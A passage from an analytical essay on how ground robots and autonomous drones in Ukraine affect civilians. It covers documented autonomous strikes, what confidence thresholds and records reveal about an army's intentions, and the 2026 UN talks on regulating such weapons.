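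## Who is harmed when robots do the fighting

Levy's explanation depends on how many of its own soldiers' deaths a public will accept, whereas Ukraine has too few soldiers to send. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that Ukraine's front-line units are often at only 50% to 60% of full strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front. Commanders have filled part of the gap with machines, including ground robots that attack positions infantry would otherwise have to storm.

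So far these robots seem to have fought mainly against soldiers, in places that most civilians had left. Flying drones have done civilians far more harm. Some of their pilots attacked civilians on purpose, and in at least one recent case the drone probably had no pilot.

### Attacks without infantry

In December 2024, Khartiia, a brigade of the Ukrainian National Guard, announced an attack using only machines. According to The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*, it used dozens of them near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. Some were ground robots with machine guns, and others were FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using video from an onboard camera.

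In summer 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade used aerial drones and explosive-laden ground robots against a Russian position in the Kharkiv region that had withstood two earlier assaults. As a robot approached a ruined dugout, the Russians inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender. The Ukrainians saw it through a drone's camera and used aerial drones to lead the two survivors to Ukrainian lines, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*.

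President Volodymyr Zelensky nevertheless announced in April 2026 that Ukraine had just taken a position with machines alone for the first time, again with Russian soldiers surrendering (Euromaidan Press, *No infantry*, 2026). The two claims to be first are hard to reconcile. Nearly all accounts of these attacks come from the units or the government, which have good reasons to publicise successes.

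Other operations show what the machines can do:

- Khartiia's Lava regiment cleared a fortified position near Kupiansk in spring 2026 and said it had killed about ten Russian soldiers. Khomenko (2026), in *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots, Video*, quotes its reminder that dozens of planners, operators, engineers and mechanics worked behind the scenes.
- The 33rd Assault Regiment sent at least two ground robots with heavy machine guns, a bomber drone and an FPV drone against two occupied buildings in the Donetsk region. It reported five Russians killed, according to razomua.media's *Instead of an assault group — a robot*.
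- A Third Assault Brigade robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days. Its operators worked from cover and used a thermal camera to see attackers at night (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine fields army of robots as Russia falls back on horses*).

In all of these accounts that explain how the robots worked, people steered or supervised them. Even the robot in UNITED24 Media's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, which can detect and track targets by itself, operated under remote supervision. Most armed ground robots in Ukraine are therefore remote weapons, with software doing some of the aiming.

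Robots also have trouble holding the ground they take. Most last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them, and soldiers must then go forward to hold a cleared trench or at least change the batteries (Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields*).

In Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near the town of Lyman, the Third Army Corps retook about 88 square kilometres (34 square miles) between March and October 2026, Axe (2026) writes in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*. Large drones dropped ground robots up to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines. Russian fire destroyed the first two, but two more reached a Russian resting point and destroyed it. The commander of the unit responsible puts its success rate at about 80%, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind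 Russian lines*. But soldiers in armoured vehicles still had to ride in and hold the ground, as Axe (2026) points out in *Armored assaults aren't dead*. Crewed aircraft had also bombed the Russian rear for months beforehand.

An attack in November 2026 went worse. Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with no soldiers among them, and Russian drones stopped them (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe's newsletter, Trench Art, reports that Russia has claimed a robot assault of its own in the Zaporizhzhia region, in which one robot blew up a charge, a second fired grenades at the surviving Ukrainians and a third laid mines.

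Fighting is a small part of what Ukraine's ground robots do. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that they carried out more than 100,000 missions between the start of 2026 and 20 August, and that only 2% of their tasks in the Third Assault Brigade are combat. The rest are mostly deliveries and evacuations. One soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The enemy destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive. Without the robots, rescuers might have died in each of those attempts.

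Ground robots can also protect civilians. In May 2026, four elderly people in a front-line town in the Lyman area, including a wounded woman, asked soldiers for help. A military unit evacuated them by ground robot and then by boat, according to *A unique operation* (2026), a notice on a Donetsk regional government website. The case also shows that civilians may still be living in front-line towns when robots start fighting there.

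### How a drone finds a target without its pilot

Jamming has pushed flying drones further towards autonomy than ground robots. Most small drones depend on a radio link, which the enemy can jam just as the drone nears its target. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead. Others carry software that takes over parts of the pilot's work.

The software can navigate by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. It can also guide the final approach, known as the "last mile", after the pilot has chosen a vehicle on the screen. In the most advanced versions, the software searches for anything resembling what it was trained to recognise, such as a military lorry. Only drones with this last ability are autonomous weapons in the ICRC's sense.

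Ukraine's Hornet drone appears to select its own targets on some flights. An analyst at the Institute for the Study of War says it can recognise and select a Russian lorry or armoured vehicle with no connection to its pilot, according to *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 report reposted by Modern Ghana. France 24 examined videos of 13 strikes and found that nine took place more than 80 kilometres behind the front.

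Distance from the fighting matters because civilian traffic usually increases with it. In an example with invented numbers, suppose a drone's software recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. The army sends enough drones to strike every vehicle the software identifies as military on three roads.

| Road | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Civilian share of strikes |
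|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the front | 100 | 2 | 95 | 0.04 | 0.04% |
| Some way back | 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 1 | 2% |
| Far behind the front | 10 | 200 | 9.5 | 4 | 30% |

The software is equally accurate on every road, yet almost a third of its strikes on the last road hit civilians. Simpson and Müller's permitted error rate would therefore have to be set for each place as well as each machine, because a drone that passed its tests at the front could be indefensible to use 80 kilometres away.

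### Mistakes and who pays for them

Real error rates are harder to predict than a fixed 2%. Schwarz and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argue in Asia Times that data from armed conflicts is scarce and almost always insufficient for such changeable conditions. Armies also use civilian vehicles. Bidochko describes Ukrainian supplies moving from large trucks to pickups and then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles on the way to the front. Software would have to attack pickups to avoid missing much of the enemy's transport, and it would eventually kill a farmer driving one.

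A soldier at a roadblock shares some of the danger of misjudging an approaching pickup. If he wrongly judges it harmless, its passengers may kill him, and if he wrongly judges it hostile, he may kill a family. An army using a drone usually loses only an opportunity when it fails to attack an enemy pickup, though the men inside may later kill its soldiers. Attacking the wrong pickup still kills the family inside. The lower risk to its own soldiers should allow the army to demand more certainty before attacking, as Arkin hoped when he described a robot that could hold its fire. But a one-way drone is lost even if it never finds a target, so commanders may be tempted to accept a doubtful one.

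People may also arrive near the target after launch. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 48 minutes to fly 80 kilometres, long enough for a bus to pull in beside the targeted fuel lorry. A pilot with a working link can turn the drone away. If the link has failed, only the software can abort the attack, and only if its designers programmed it to detect people near the target. If they did not, any resulting harm would fall entirely on the bus passengers. Infantry close enough to see the lorry would probably see the bus too, but would be in danger while they waited for it to leave.

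Old information causes a different kind of mistake. The software may correctly recognise a building after the soldiers in it have left and a family has moved in, much as Koriša's displaced residents were sleeping where NATO expected a command post. An infantry patrol could find this out at the door, at some risk to itself. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, also warns that software that keeps learning during operations may pick up new errors after the army has tested it, so even a recent test can be out of date.

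Failing to recognise surrender mostly harms enemy soldiers. The Russians with the cardboard sign survived because people were watching and could read it. Wood says that machines can already recognise raised hands, but their training data may not include an improvised signal like a message on cardboard. Accepting a surrender in person is dangerous because it may be a trick. A robot with a live camera removes that danger while leaving the decision to a person. A drone with no link to an operator also removes the danger, but it takes away the enemy's chance to surrender.

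### Pilots who attack civilians on purpose

Many drone attacks on Ukrainian civilians are deliberate, unlike the errors above, in which the attacker would rather have hit something else.

Short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in October 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). They caused 19% of the month's civilian casualties. Glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, caused 18%, and long-range missiles and drones caused 55%. Together, these weapons, which keep their users far from the people they hit, caused about nine in ten civilian casualties.

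All weapons together killed 372 civilians and injured 1,981 that month, almost twice as many as in October 2025. More civilians died in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026).

The monitors' monthly figures do not separate casualties of deliberate drone attacks from those of mistakes, or casualties of piloted drones from those of software-guided ones. The clearest findings about intention come from the Kherson region, where the Dnipro river divides the two armies. In May 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up, concluded that Russian forces there had committed murder as a crime against humanity. Since July 2024, drone pilots across the river had attacked people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, and had struck ambulances. The attacks had killed almost 150 civilians,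 and videos of some attacks appeared on Russian Telegram channels. That October the commission reported the same pattern in neighbouring regions and found that the attacks had also forced people to leave their homes. Russia denies targeting civilians.

A drone pilot who follows a cyclist down a street through a live camera has the clear view and the time that Strawser and Arkin hoped would make attackers more careful. Drone pilots have become prime targets for the other side, but the cyclist cannot hurt him, and he would lose nothing by letting her go. Such attacks are not really risk transfer, because killing the cyclist makes no soldier safer. The doctrine of double effect forbids them.

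Kherson therefore shows that safety alone doesn't produce restraint, because a pilot who is safe still needs a reason not to shoot. Safety may still help an army that already wants to spare civilians.

Orders can restrain drone pilots. Kherson's casualties fell to six dead and 105 injured in October 2026, which monitors link partly to a temporary local ceasefire. They recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region while it lasted, though mines continued to hurt people. The ceasefire presumably stopped artillery as well as drones, so its effect on drone pilots can't be separated out. Still, the drop fits the evidence from Pakistan and Afghanistan that harm to civilians depends heavily on what commanders permit.

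Replacing those pilots with software might not have helped the people of Kherson. A drone that attacked only armoured vehicles would have spared the cyclist, but the army that tolerated attacks on cyclists would have chosen the drone's targets.

### Which autonomous attacks are documented

The best-documented case of an autonomous weapon killing civilians comes from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian investigators found that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times).

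According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. They carried small commercial Nvidia computers with unencrypted contents, so investigators could see the stored terrain images and the kinds of target the software had been trained to recognise. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs. However, the reporters saw two other drones from the attacks on the city, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The evidence that Russia was using autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia is strong, but it is somewhat less direct for the drone that killed them.

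Autonomy was probably not the main reason these people died. The drone seems to have failed to steer round a wall, and an ordinary guided weapon can fail in the same way. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at petrol stations as well as at military recruitment centres, which are targets that people chose.

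Ukraine may have used autonomous drones against soldiers two years earlier. In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a 2024 trial that sent ten small drones to the front in what he called "Terminator mode". AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that there was no link or video and that "everything it sees will be killed". Pilots who flew other drones over the area afterwards concluded that the weapons had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck" (Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026)). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. The account rests largely on Kokhanovskyy, whose company makes drones.

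If he is right, only the choice of area protected anyone who was not a Russian soldier. Chasiv Yar was a ruined battlefield by then, so few civilians were likely to be there. But without video, the army could not know whom the drones had attacked until it checked afterward, and here it checked only from the air.

The evidence from other wars is weaker. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones and other weapons had attacked retreating forces in Libya the previous year. The weapons included the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which the panel said could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or establish that one had chosen its own target there, though newspapers took the report to describe the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer said an operator had to approve attacks.

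GIGA states that autonomous weapons are already in use in Gaza and Sudan and cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters in cities. It lists no weapon specifically for either war, and the two it lists for Ukraine, the Switchblade and the Shahed-136, have a "human in the loop". Lavender was a decision-support system, so it does not count as an autonomous weapon. Armies may well have used autonomous weapons in Gaza or Sudan, but the claim needs at least a date, a place and some evidence that no person chose the target.

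| Place | What the evidence supports | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Russia used drones that could choose a target without a link; a drone killed three civilians | Whether the published wreckage evidence applies to that exact drone |
| Near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | A drone maker says his weapons killed Russian soldiers on their own | Independent confirmation, and who the dead were |
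| Libya, 2020 | Forces had a weapon that could attack without a link | That it chose a target itself, or killed anyone |
| Gaza and Sudan | General claims of use | Any particular attack |

Such cases will stay hard to prove. A drone with an antenna may still have chosen its own target after losing the signal, and its wreckage may look the same as a piloted drone's. Investigators could read the computers from the Zaporizhzhia drones partly because some of the drones failed to explode and their data was unencrypted.

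### The missing comparison

None of this shows whether civilians are safer when a robot enters a building than when a platoon does. Units choose which robot assaults to publicise, and they report how many Russians they killed or captured but not who else was nearby. Three successful captures are good evidence that a robot's operator can wait and accept a surrender, but they don't show how often operators shoot instead.

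National casualty figures do not isolate the effect of ground robots on civilians. Civilian casualties were 63% higher in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while Ukraine's use of ground robots grew sharply. The robots did not cause the rise, since most of them were carrying supplies, and missiles and long-range drones caused most of the casualties in October.

Civilian deaths in occupied territory are especially hard to verify. The monitors verified 12 there in October 2026, while Russian authorities claimed at least 90. The monitors have no access to the territory and could not check most of the Russian claims. Yet Ukraine sends robots there to hunt for targets along Russian supply routes, and some of the people on those roads may be Ukrainians who live nearby.

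A useful study would compare robot and infantry assaults on similar buildings, count the civilians inside before and after, and record what the commander would have done without a robot. With 12 fighters on ten kilometres of front, the commander may otherwise have shelled the building or left it alone. Some experts Kramer cites argue that weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. They may be right, but only if the commander would otherwise have fired the shell.

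Armies already have part of the evidence because drones film many of these assaults from above, but the footage would not show who was in a cellar.

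## What can show intention when no soldier is at risk

Film of a robot waiting at a door doesn't show why it held its fire. Frank Richards shouted into the cellars to avoid killing a family, and the risk he took makes that motive easy to believe. A robot may wait because its software is slow or its operator has lost the video feed. It may also wait to spare civilians, because an officer decided weeks earlier that it should never fire at someone it had not identified.

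### Whether a machine needs reasons of its own

Critics say these weapons remove the evidence of right intention, for two reasons. The first is that nobody on the attacking side is present to accept danger for a family's sake, which is equally true of a piloted drone. The second applies only to autonomous weapons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Jay Strawser argued in 2015 that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even if it makes the same decisions as a good soldier. They compare such a machine to a soldier who fights in a just war and follows the rules of war, but is there because he hates the enemy's race. Most people feel that something is wrong with his killing, even if his conduct is faultless.

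Part of that unease is about what the racist soldier will do when nobody is watching. This worry does not apply to a machine, which has no hidden hatred to act on. But the thought that somebody should take a person's life seriously before ending it still applies. An officer could do that before launch, if he knows well enough whom the weapon is likely to hit.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler gives the usual reply that no weapon, whether a rifle or a cruise missile, has ever had intentions. Double effect applies to the commander, who has to judge that the harm is proportionate and that no less harmful means is available. Filler thinks that a commander who acts on an algorithm's advice without questioning it is doing the same thing as one who orders fire on an unverified report.

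This reply works well when the commander knows roughly what the weapon will do. An officer who releases an anti-tank weapon over a column of tanks on an empty plain is clearly aiming at the tanks. The reply works badly for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee, because a commander can hardly be trying to reduce a harm he cannot estimate. Filler accepts this and says a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that its users cannot understand. The critics are therefore largely right about opaque weapons, though the problem is the commander's ignorance and has little to do with the machine's lack of a mind.

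The reply also moves too quickly from responsibility to intention. Filler points to the US Navy, where a captain is held responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. That is a good rule, but the sleeping captain was not trying to prevent the collision. A law can likewise make a commander responsible for every death a drone causes even if no one tried to prevent those deaths.

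With autonomous weapons, the work is spread among many people, so it can easily happen that nobody tries to reduce the harm they foresee to civilians. Suppose that engineers train a drone to recognise lorries, a ministry buys it to save soldiers' lives, a planner picks a road, and a commander launches it on schedule. All of them have legitimate aims, and none wants to kill a family driving home along that road. They satisfy the ordinary doctrine of double effect. But Walzer's double intention also requires somebody to try to reduce the foreseen harm, and each of the four may have assumed that another was doing so. An army can prevent this by making one officer responsible for reducing the harm, with the power to delay the drone or rule out the road.

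In *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*, Jaura (2026) argues for a "human right to hesitate", since a person can refuse an order or notice a child who has wandered into view. Software can also stop an attack, but only in situations that somebody planned for, so its pauses are evidence of what its designers and commanders cared about beforehand. When no person is watching, there is no evidence of whether a soldier would have been merciful in a situation that no one had imagined.

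### Costs that an indifferent army would avoid

Richards's shout was informative because a soldier who cared nothing for the villagers would probably have kept quiet. Any substitute has to pass the same test, because a sacrifice that an indifferent army would also have made is little evidence of concern for civilians. Kasher and Yadlin were right that the sacrifice need not involve physical danger.

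Calling off an attack on a confirmed target because children have appeared is strong evidence that an army intends to spare civilians, since an indifferent army would have fired. But even an indifferent army would call off attacks because of cloud, a jammed link, a shortage of missiles, or doubt about whether the wanted man is at home. The useful figure is therefore the number of attacks called off only because of civilians.

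The number of attacks an army calls off because of civilians depends on what it planned in the first place. Suppose one army plans 1,000 attacks and calls off 200 of them because of civilians, while another plans 500 and calls off 20. The second army is not necessarily less careful, because it may have rejected its dangerous plans before anyone counted them. A similar problem arises when officers review a computer's proposed targets. If the system is wrong about one person in ten and the reviewers approve every name, they either cannot spot the mistakes or are not looking for them, and either way their approval adds nothing.

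Long surveillance is weaker evidence of concern for civilians than it appears, because an indifferent army also wants to hit the right man and may follow him for days to learn whom he meets. The analysts who watched Zemari Ahmadi for eight hours in Kabul were looking for a bomb. Surveillance shows concern for civilians mainly when it continues after the army is sure of its target, for example until the neighbours have gone out.

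Very short checks can be stronger evidence of intention than long ones. If the Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was typical, checking 1,000 names took less than six hours. At ten minutes a name, it would take one officer about 167 hours, or roughly four weeks. An army planning hundreds of air strikes can normally spare that time, though less easily in the first days of a war. Because the extra work is such a small burden, doing it would be only weak evidence of care, but refusing to do it is fairly strong evidence of indifference.

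The loss of machines is the closest equivalent to the danger that soldiers used to accept. If the enemy destroys a robot while its operator is trying to find out who is in a room, the army has lost a machine that it could have kept by shooting first. Investigators would need to know that the operator had a chance to fire and held back, since losing a robot that got stuck in the mud doesn't show restraint. They would also need to know what the robot was worth to the army. One way to judge this is to look at how many robots the same army will lose to rescue its own soldiers. A Ukrainian unit, for example, lost six robots trying to bring back one trapped soldier and then sent a seventh. Probably few armies have considered how many they would lose to check whether civilians were in a building.

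Money spent on testing is ambiguous evidence of intention, because every army wants weapons that work. An army indifferent to civilians would pay to train a drone to find tanks, but it would have less reason to pay for training the drone to detect a bus beside the tank or to break off when people walk into view. The best evidence would be that an army delayed or withdrew a weapon because it failed tests of these protections for civilians, even though it found its targets well.

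It also matters where the tests take place. Filler describes a system trained in cities that reliably flags certain behaviour as hostile, although that behaviour is ordinary in the countryside. The system could pass every urban test and still be dangerous in a farming district, so heavy spending on urban testing would not show care for the farmers there.

Publishing a limit on civilian deaths puts an army at some disadvantage, since critics can hold the army to it and enemy fighters can exploit it by staying close to families. But an army that does not mean to keep to the limit loses almost nothing by publishing it. Announcements can also come after a practice has begun. President Obama seems to have announced the "near-certainty" standard about two years after it was put into practice.

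Limits that an army wanted to keep secret can be better evidence of intention. The reported Israeli order that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike on an ordinary fighter is credible partly because the army had no motive to invent it.

Inquiries and compensation come after the deaths, so they are weak evidence of what the attackers intended, but they are better evidence of whether an army wants to avoid the next mistake. An indifferent army would avoid an inquiry that might embarrass its officers, unless reporters had made one unavoidable, as they did after the Kabul strike. An inquiry into deaths that no journalist has discovered is therefore a much stronger sign that the army wants to prevent more of them.

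Compensation usually costs too little to show much about an army's intentions. Suppose an army pays $5,000 to the family of each civilian it kills. In the earlier example of the $30,000 robot, waiting to identify people cost the army $120,000 per death averted, 24 times as much. An army that cared only about its budget would fire early and pay the families. It might even pay them generously if it needed the local population's support.

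### What a confidence threshold reveals

Software that selects people as targets creates evidence of intention that infantry never produced. Such a system typically scores each person on how closely he resembles a known fighter, and somebody has to decide what score is high enough to flag him. Raising this confidence threshold spares civilians whom the software has mistaken for fighters, but it also lets real fighters go.

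Suppose that a low threshold flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 are civilians, and a high one flags 600, of whom 6 are civilians. By choosing the high threshold, an army gives up 306 attacks on fighters to avoid 94 attacks on civilians. An army indifferent to civilian deaths would want to keep those 306 attacks. The choice therefore passes the test, even though the officer who makes it is safe at a desk.

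The high threshold may still endanger soldiers later, because the fighters who escape go on fighting. If each of them had a 2% chance of eventually killing a soldier, about six soldiers would die as a result. Choosing the low threshold would save those six but kill 94 more civilians, a risk transfer ratio of more than 15:1. It would meet Luban's one-to-one limit only if each escaped fighter had about a 31% chance of killing a soldier. The decision therefore still affects the danger to soldiers, but that danger is spread over people who will never know that somebody accepted it for them.

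An observer learns more from the choice if he knows what else was on offer. The table adds a middle threshold to the example.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters given up for each civilian spared, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 100 | |
| Middle | 770 | 30 | 1.9 |
| High | 594 | 6 | 7.3 |

An army that chooses the middle threshold will let about two fighters go to spare one civilian, but not seven, while an army that chooses the high one over it will let at least seven go. Someone who compared only the low and high thresholds would calculate an average of 3.3 fighters per civilian spared and underestimate how many the second army was willing to let go. A record of the chosen setting is therefore of limited use unless it also includes the settings that officers rejected.

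Choosing the high threshold may also involve no sacrifice. Suppose the army has only enough bombs for 500 attacks and picks its targets at random from the list. With the low threshold it would hit 450 fighters and 50 civilians, and with the high one 495 fighters and 5 civilians. Even an army indifferent to civilians would choose the high threshold, to avoid wasting bombs. It would give up no attacks, because it could make only 500 either way. An investigator would therefore need to know how many attacks the army could have made before drawing any conclusion about its intention.

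A high threshold also does not protect the families of the men who remain on the list, and family members were most of the dead in the earlier Lavender example.

### How records mislead

Armies have legitimate reasons to keep such records secret, since a fighter who knew which habits raised his score could change them. If every army keeps its records secret, the secrecy gives an outsider no reason to think worse of one army than of another. Similarly, when no unit can take a risk, an observer learns nothing about their intentions.

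Selective publication is a bigger problem. Suppose an army has files on 400 attacks, 40 of which show obvious carelessness. If the army chooses 20 files to release, all 20 will presumably look good. If an independent auditor draws 20 at random instead, the chance that all 20 look good is about one in nine, and it falls to about 1% if the auditor draws 40. An army that lets an outsider choose takes a risk that a careless army would want to avoid. The auditor could keep the details secret and still publish the number of files that show carelessness.

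Random sampling does not help if the files are false. Planners can list attacks they never meant to carry out and then call them off. A developer can design the scoring so that nearly everyone gets 95% or more, so a 95% threshold sounds strict but excludes hardly anybody. Error rates have the same weakness, because an army that records unidentified dead men as fighters will judge its software to be very accurate.

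Once commanders count the attacks that units call off, units have a reason to exaggerate the number. Those who keep honest records may also suffer for it. The New York Times could reveal the early reports of civilian deaths in Kabul only because the American military had kept them on file. Requiring every army to keep such files would at least remove the advantage of having none.

Filler separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for what happened. Software can help with traceability because it can store the information it used and the options it rejected more faithfully than a frightened officer remembers them. An observer needs those rejected options in the threshold example. But a file showing that a man scored 97% does not establish that anyone thought about whether to kill him. Filler also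 warns of a "moral car wash", in which leaders come to see a killing as technically authorised and stop regarding it as their own act. Careful records could make this easier if officers keep them mainly to protect themselves.

### What the rules put on record

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take precautions but does not require them to record what they gave up in doing so. Any such requirement has to come from national policy or a new treaty.

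The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in 2023. According to Jaura, it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and provides extra review for certain autonomous systems. A review before a weapon enters service ought to leave a record of test results and design decisions, but it would show much less about what happens afterwards, such as how often operators hold back or how many machines they lose while waiting. Jaura also asks whether human supervision can be real if one person has to watch hundreds of weapons, and the phrase "appropriate levels" is too vague to answer that.

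The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm was better suited to producing the missing evidence, because it covered actual operations. But in March 2025, American news organisations reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the offices responsible for it. Without permanent staff to investigate civilian deaths, an army is likely to examine mainly the cases that journalists raise.

A treaty could go further, and since 2024 a group of government experts has been drafting elements of one on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft as it stood in July 2026. The draft would bar states from using weapons whose effects they could not anticipate and limit. States would have to test weapons in realistic and varied conditions, and the way the weapons work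 would have to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The draft also set out specific measures to keep the weapons under human judgement and control.

Of these rules, the traceability requirement comes closest to producing a record of thresholds and aborted attacks. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes a meeting that January at which some participants objected that earlier wording on traceability and reliability was missing from the draft. Even with the wording restored, a state could keep the resulting records secret unless the treaty also gave outsiders a right to inspect them.

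The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiation but wanted two more rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The other would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships, because other objects can change status. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be taking civilians home by the time the weapon arrives. Earlier drafts had included the second rule, but negotiators removed it.

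A position paper from the ICRC (2026) goes further. It would limit how long, over what area and on what scale an autonomous weapon may operate, and keep it out of places where civilians are present. People would have to be able to supervise the weapon and shut it down in time, and where necessary it would have to destroy or disable itself.

Rules of this kind reduce the need to judge intentions. Investigators can sometimes read a drone's stored target profiles, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. Under the ICRC's ban, a stored profile of a human being would be enough to prove a violation, regardless of what the commander intended or how long he hesitated. But the ban would also rule out the patient, well-tested robot that Arkin hoped for, if it chose its own human targets. The ICRC doubts that such a robot is realistic, because it is so hard for a machine to recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier.

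The ban would not cover decision-support systems such as Lavender. For these, the ICRC recommends rigorous testing, training against automation bias, the ability to challenge what the software proposes, and reviews after each action. If armies followed this advice, they would create many of the records that the threshold example requires. However, the recommendations are preliminary and not binding.

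The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and passed the matter to the convention's review conference in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

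The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that Israel also opposed binding rules. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the conference ended on 21 November. The states agreed only that the experts should "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. They will decide at the end whether it should be binding.

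The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

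Russia argues that existing law is enough, and it is partly right, because the duties to verify targets and minimise civilian harm already apply to a state that launches an autonomous drone. But those duties give outsiders very little to check, and Russia launched the drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. No treaty from this process can require armies to keep records before the end of 2028, and the result may not be binding even then.

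Supporters of regulation could negotiate elsewhere, as states did over anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Jaura argues that treaties like these can stigmatise a weapon and change military behaviour even if the major powers stay out. But such a treaty would not bind the states that stayed out, which would probably include those that use autonomous weapons most. Their refusal to join would be some evidence of their priorities, but it would be ambiguous, because a state might refuse out of concern for civilians if it believed the weapons were safer for them than artillery.

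An army could also volunteer for random audits of its files before a treaty required them. While no other army did so, volunteering would be a sign of good faith, since a careless army would have more to fear from an audit. If a treaty later required every army to be audited, being audited would no longer distinguish one army from another. Investigators would then have to compare the files' contents, including how many fighters each army had let go to spare one civilian.
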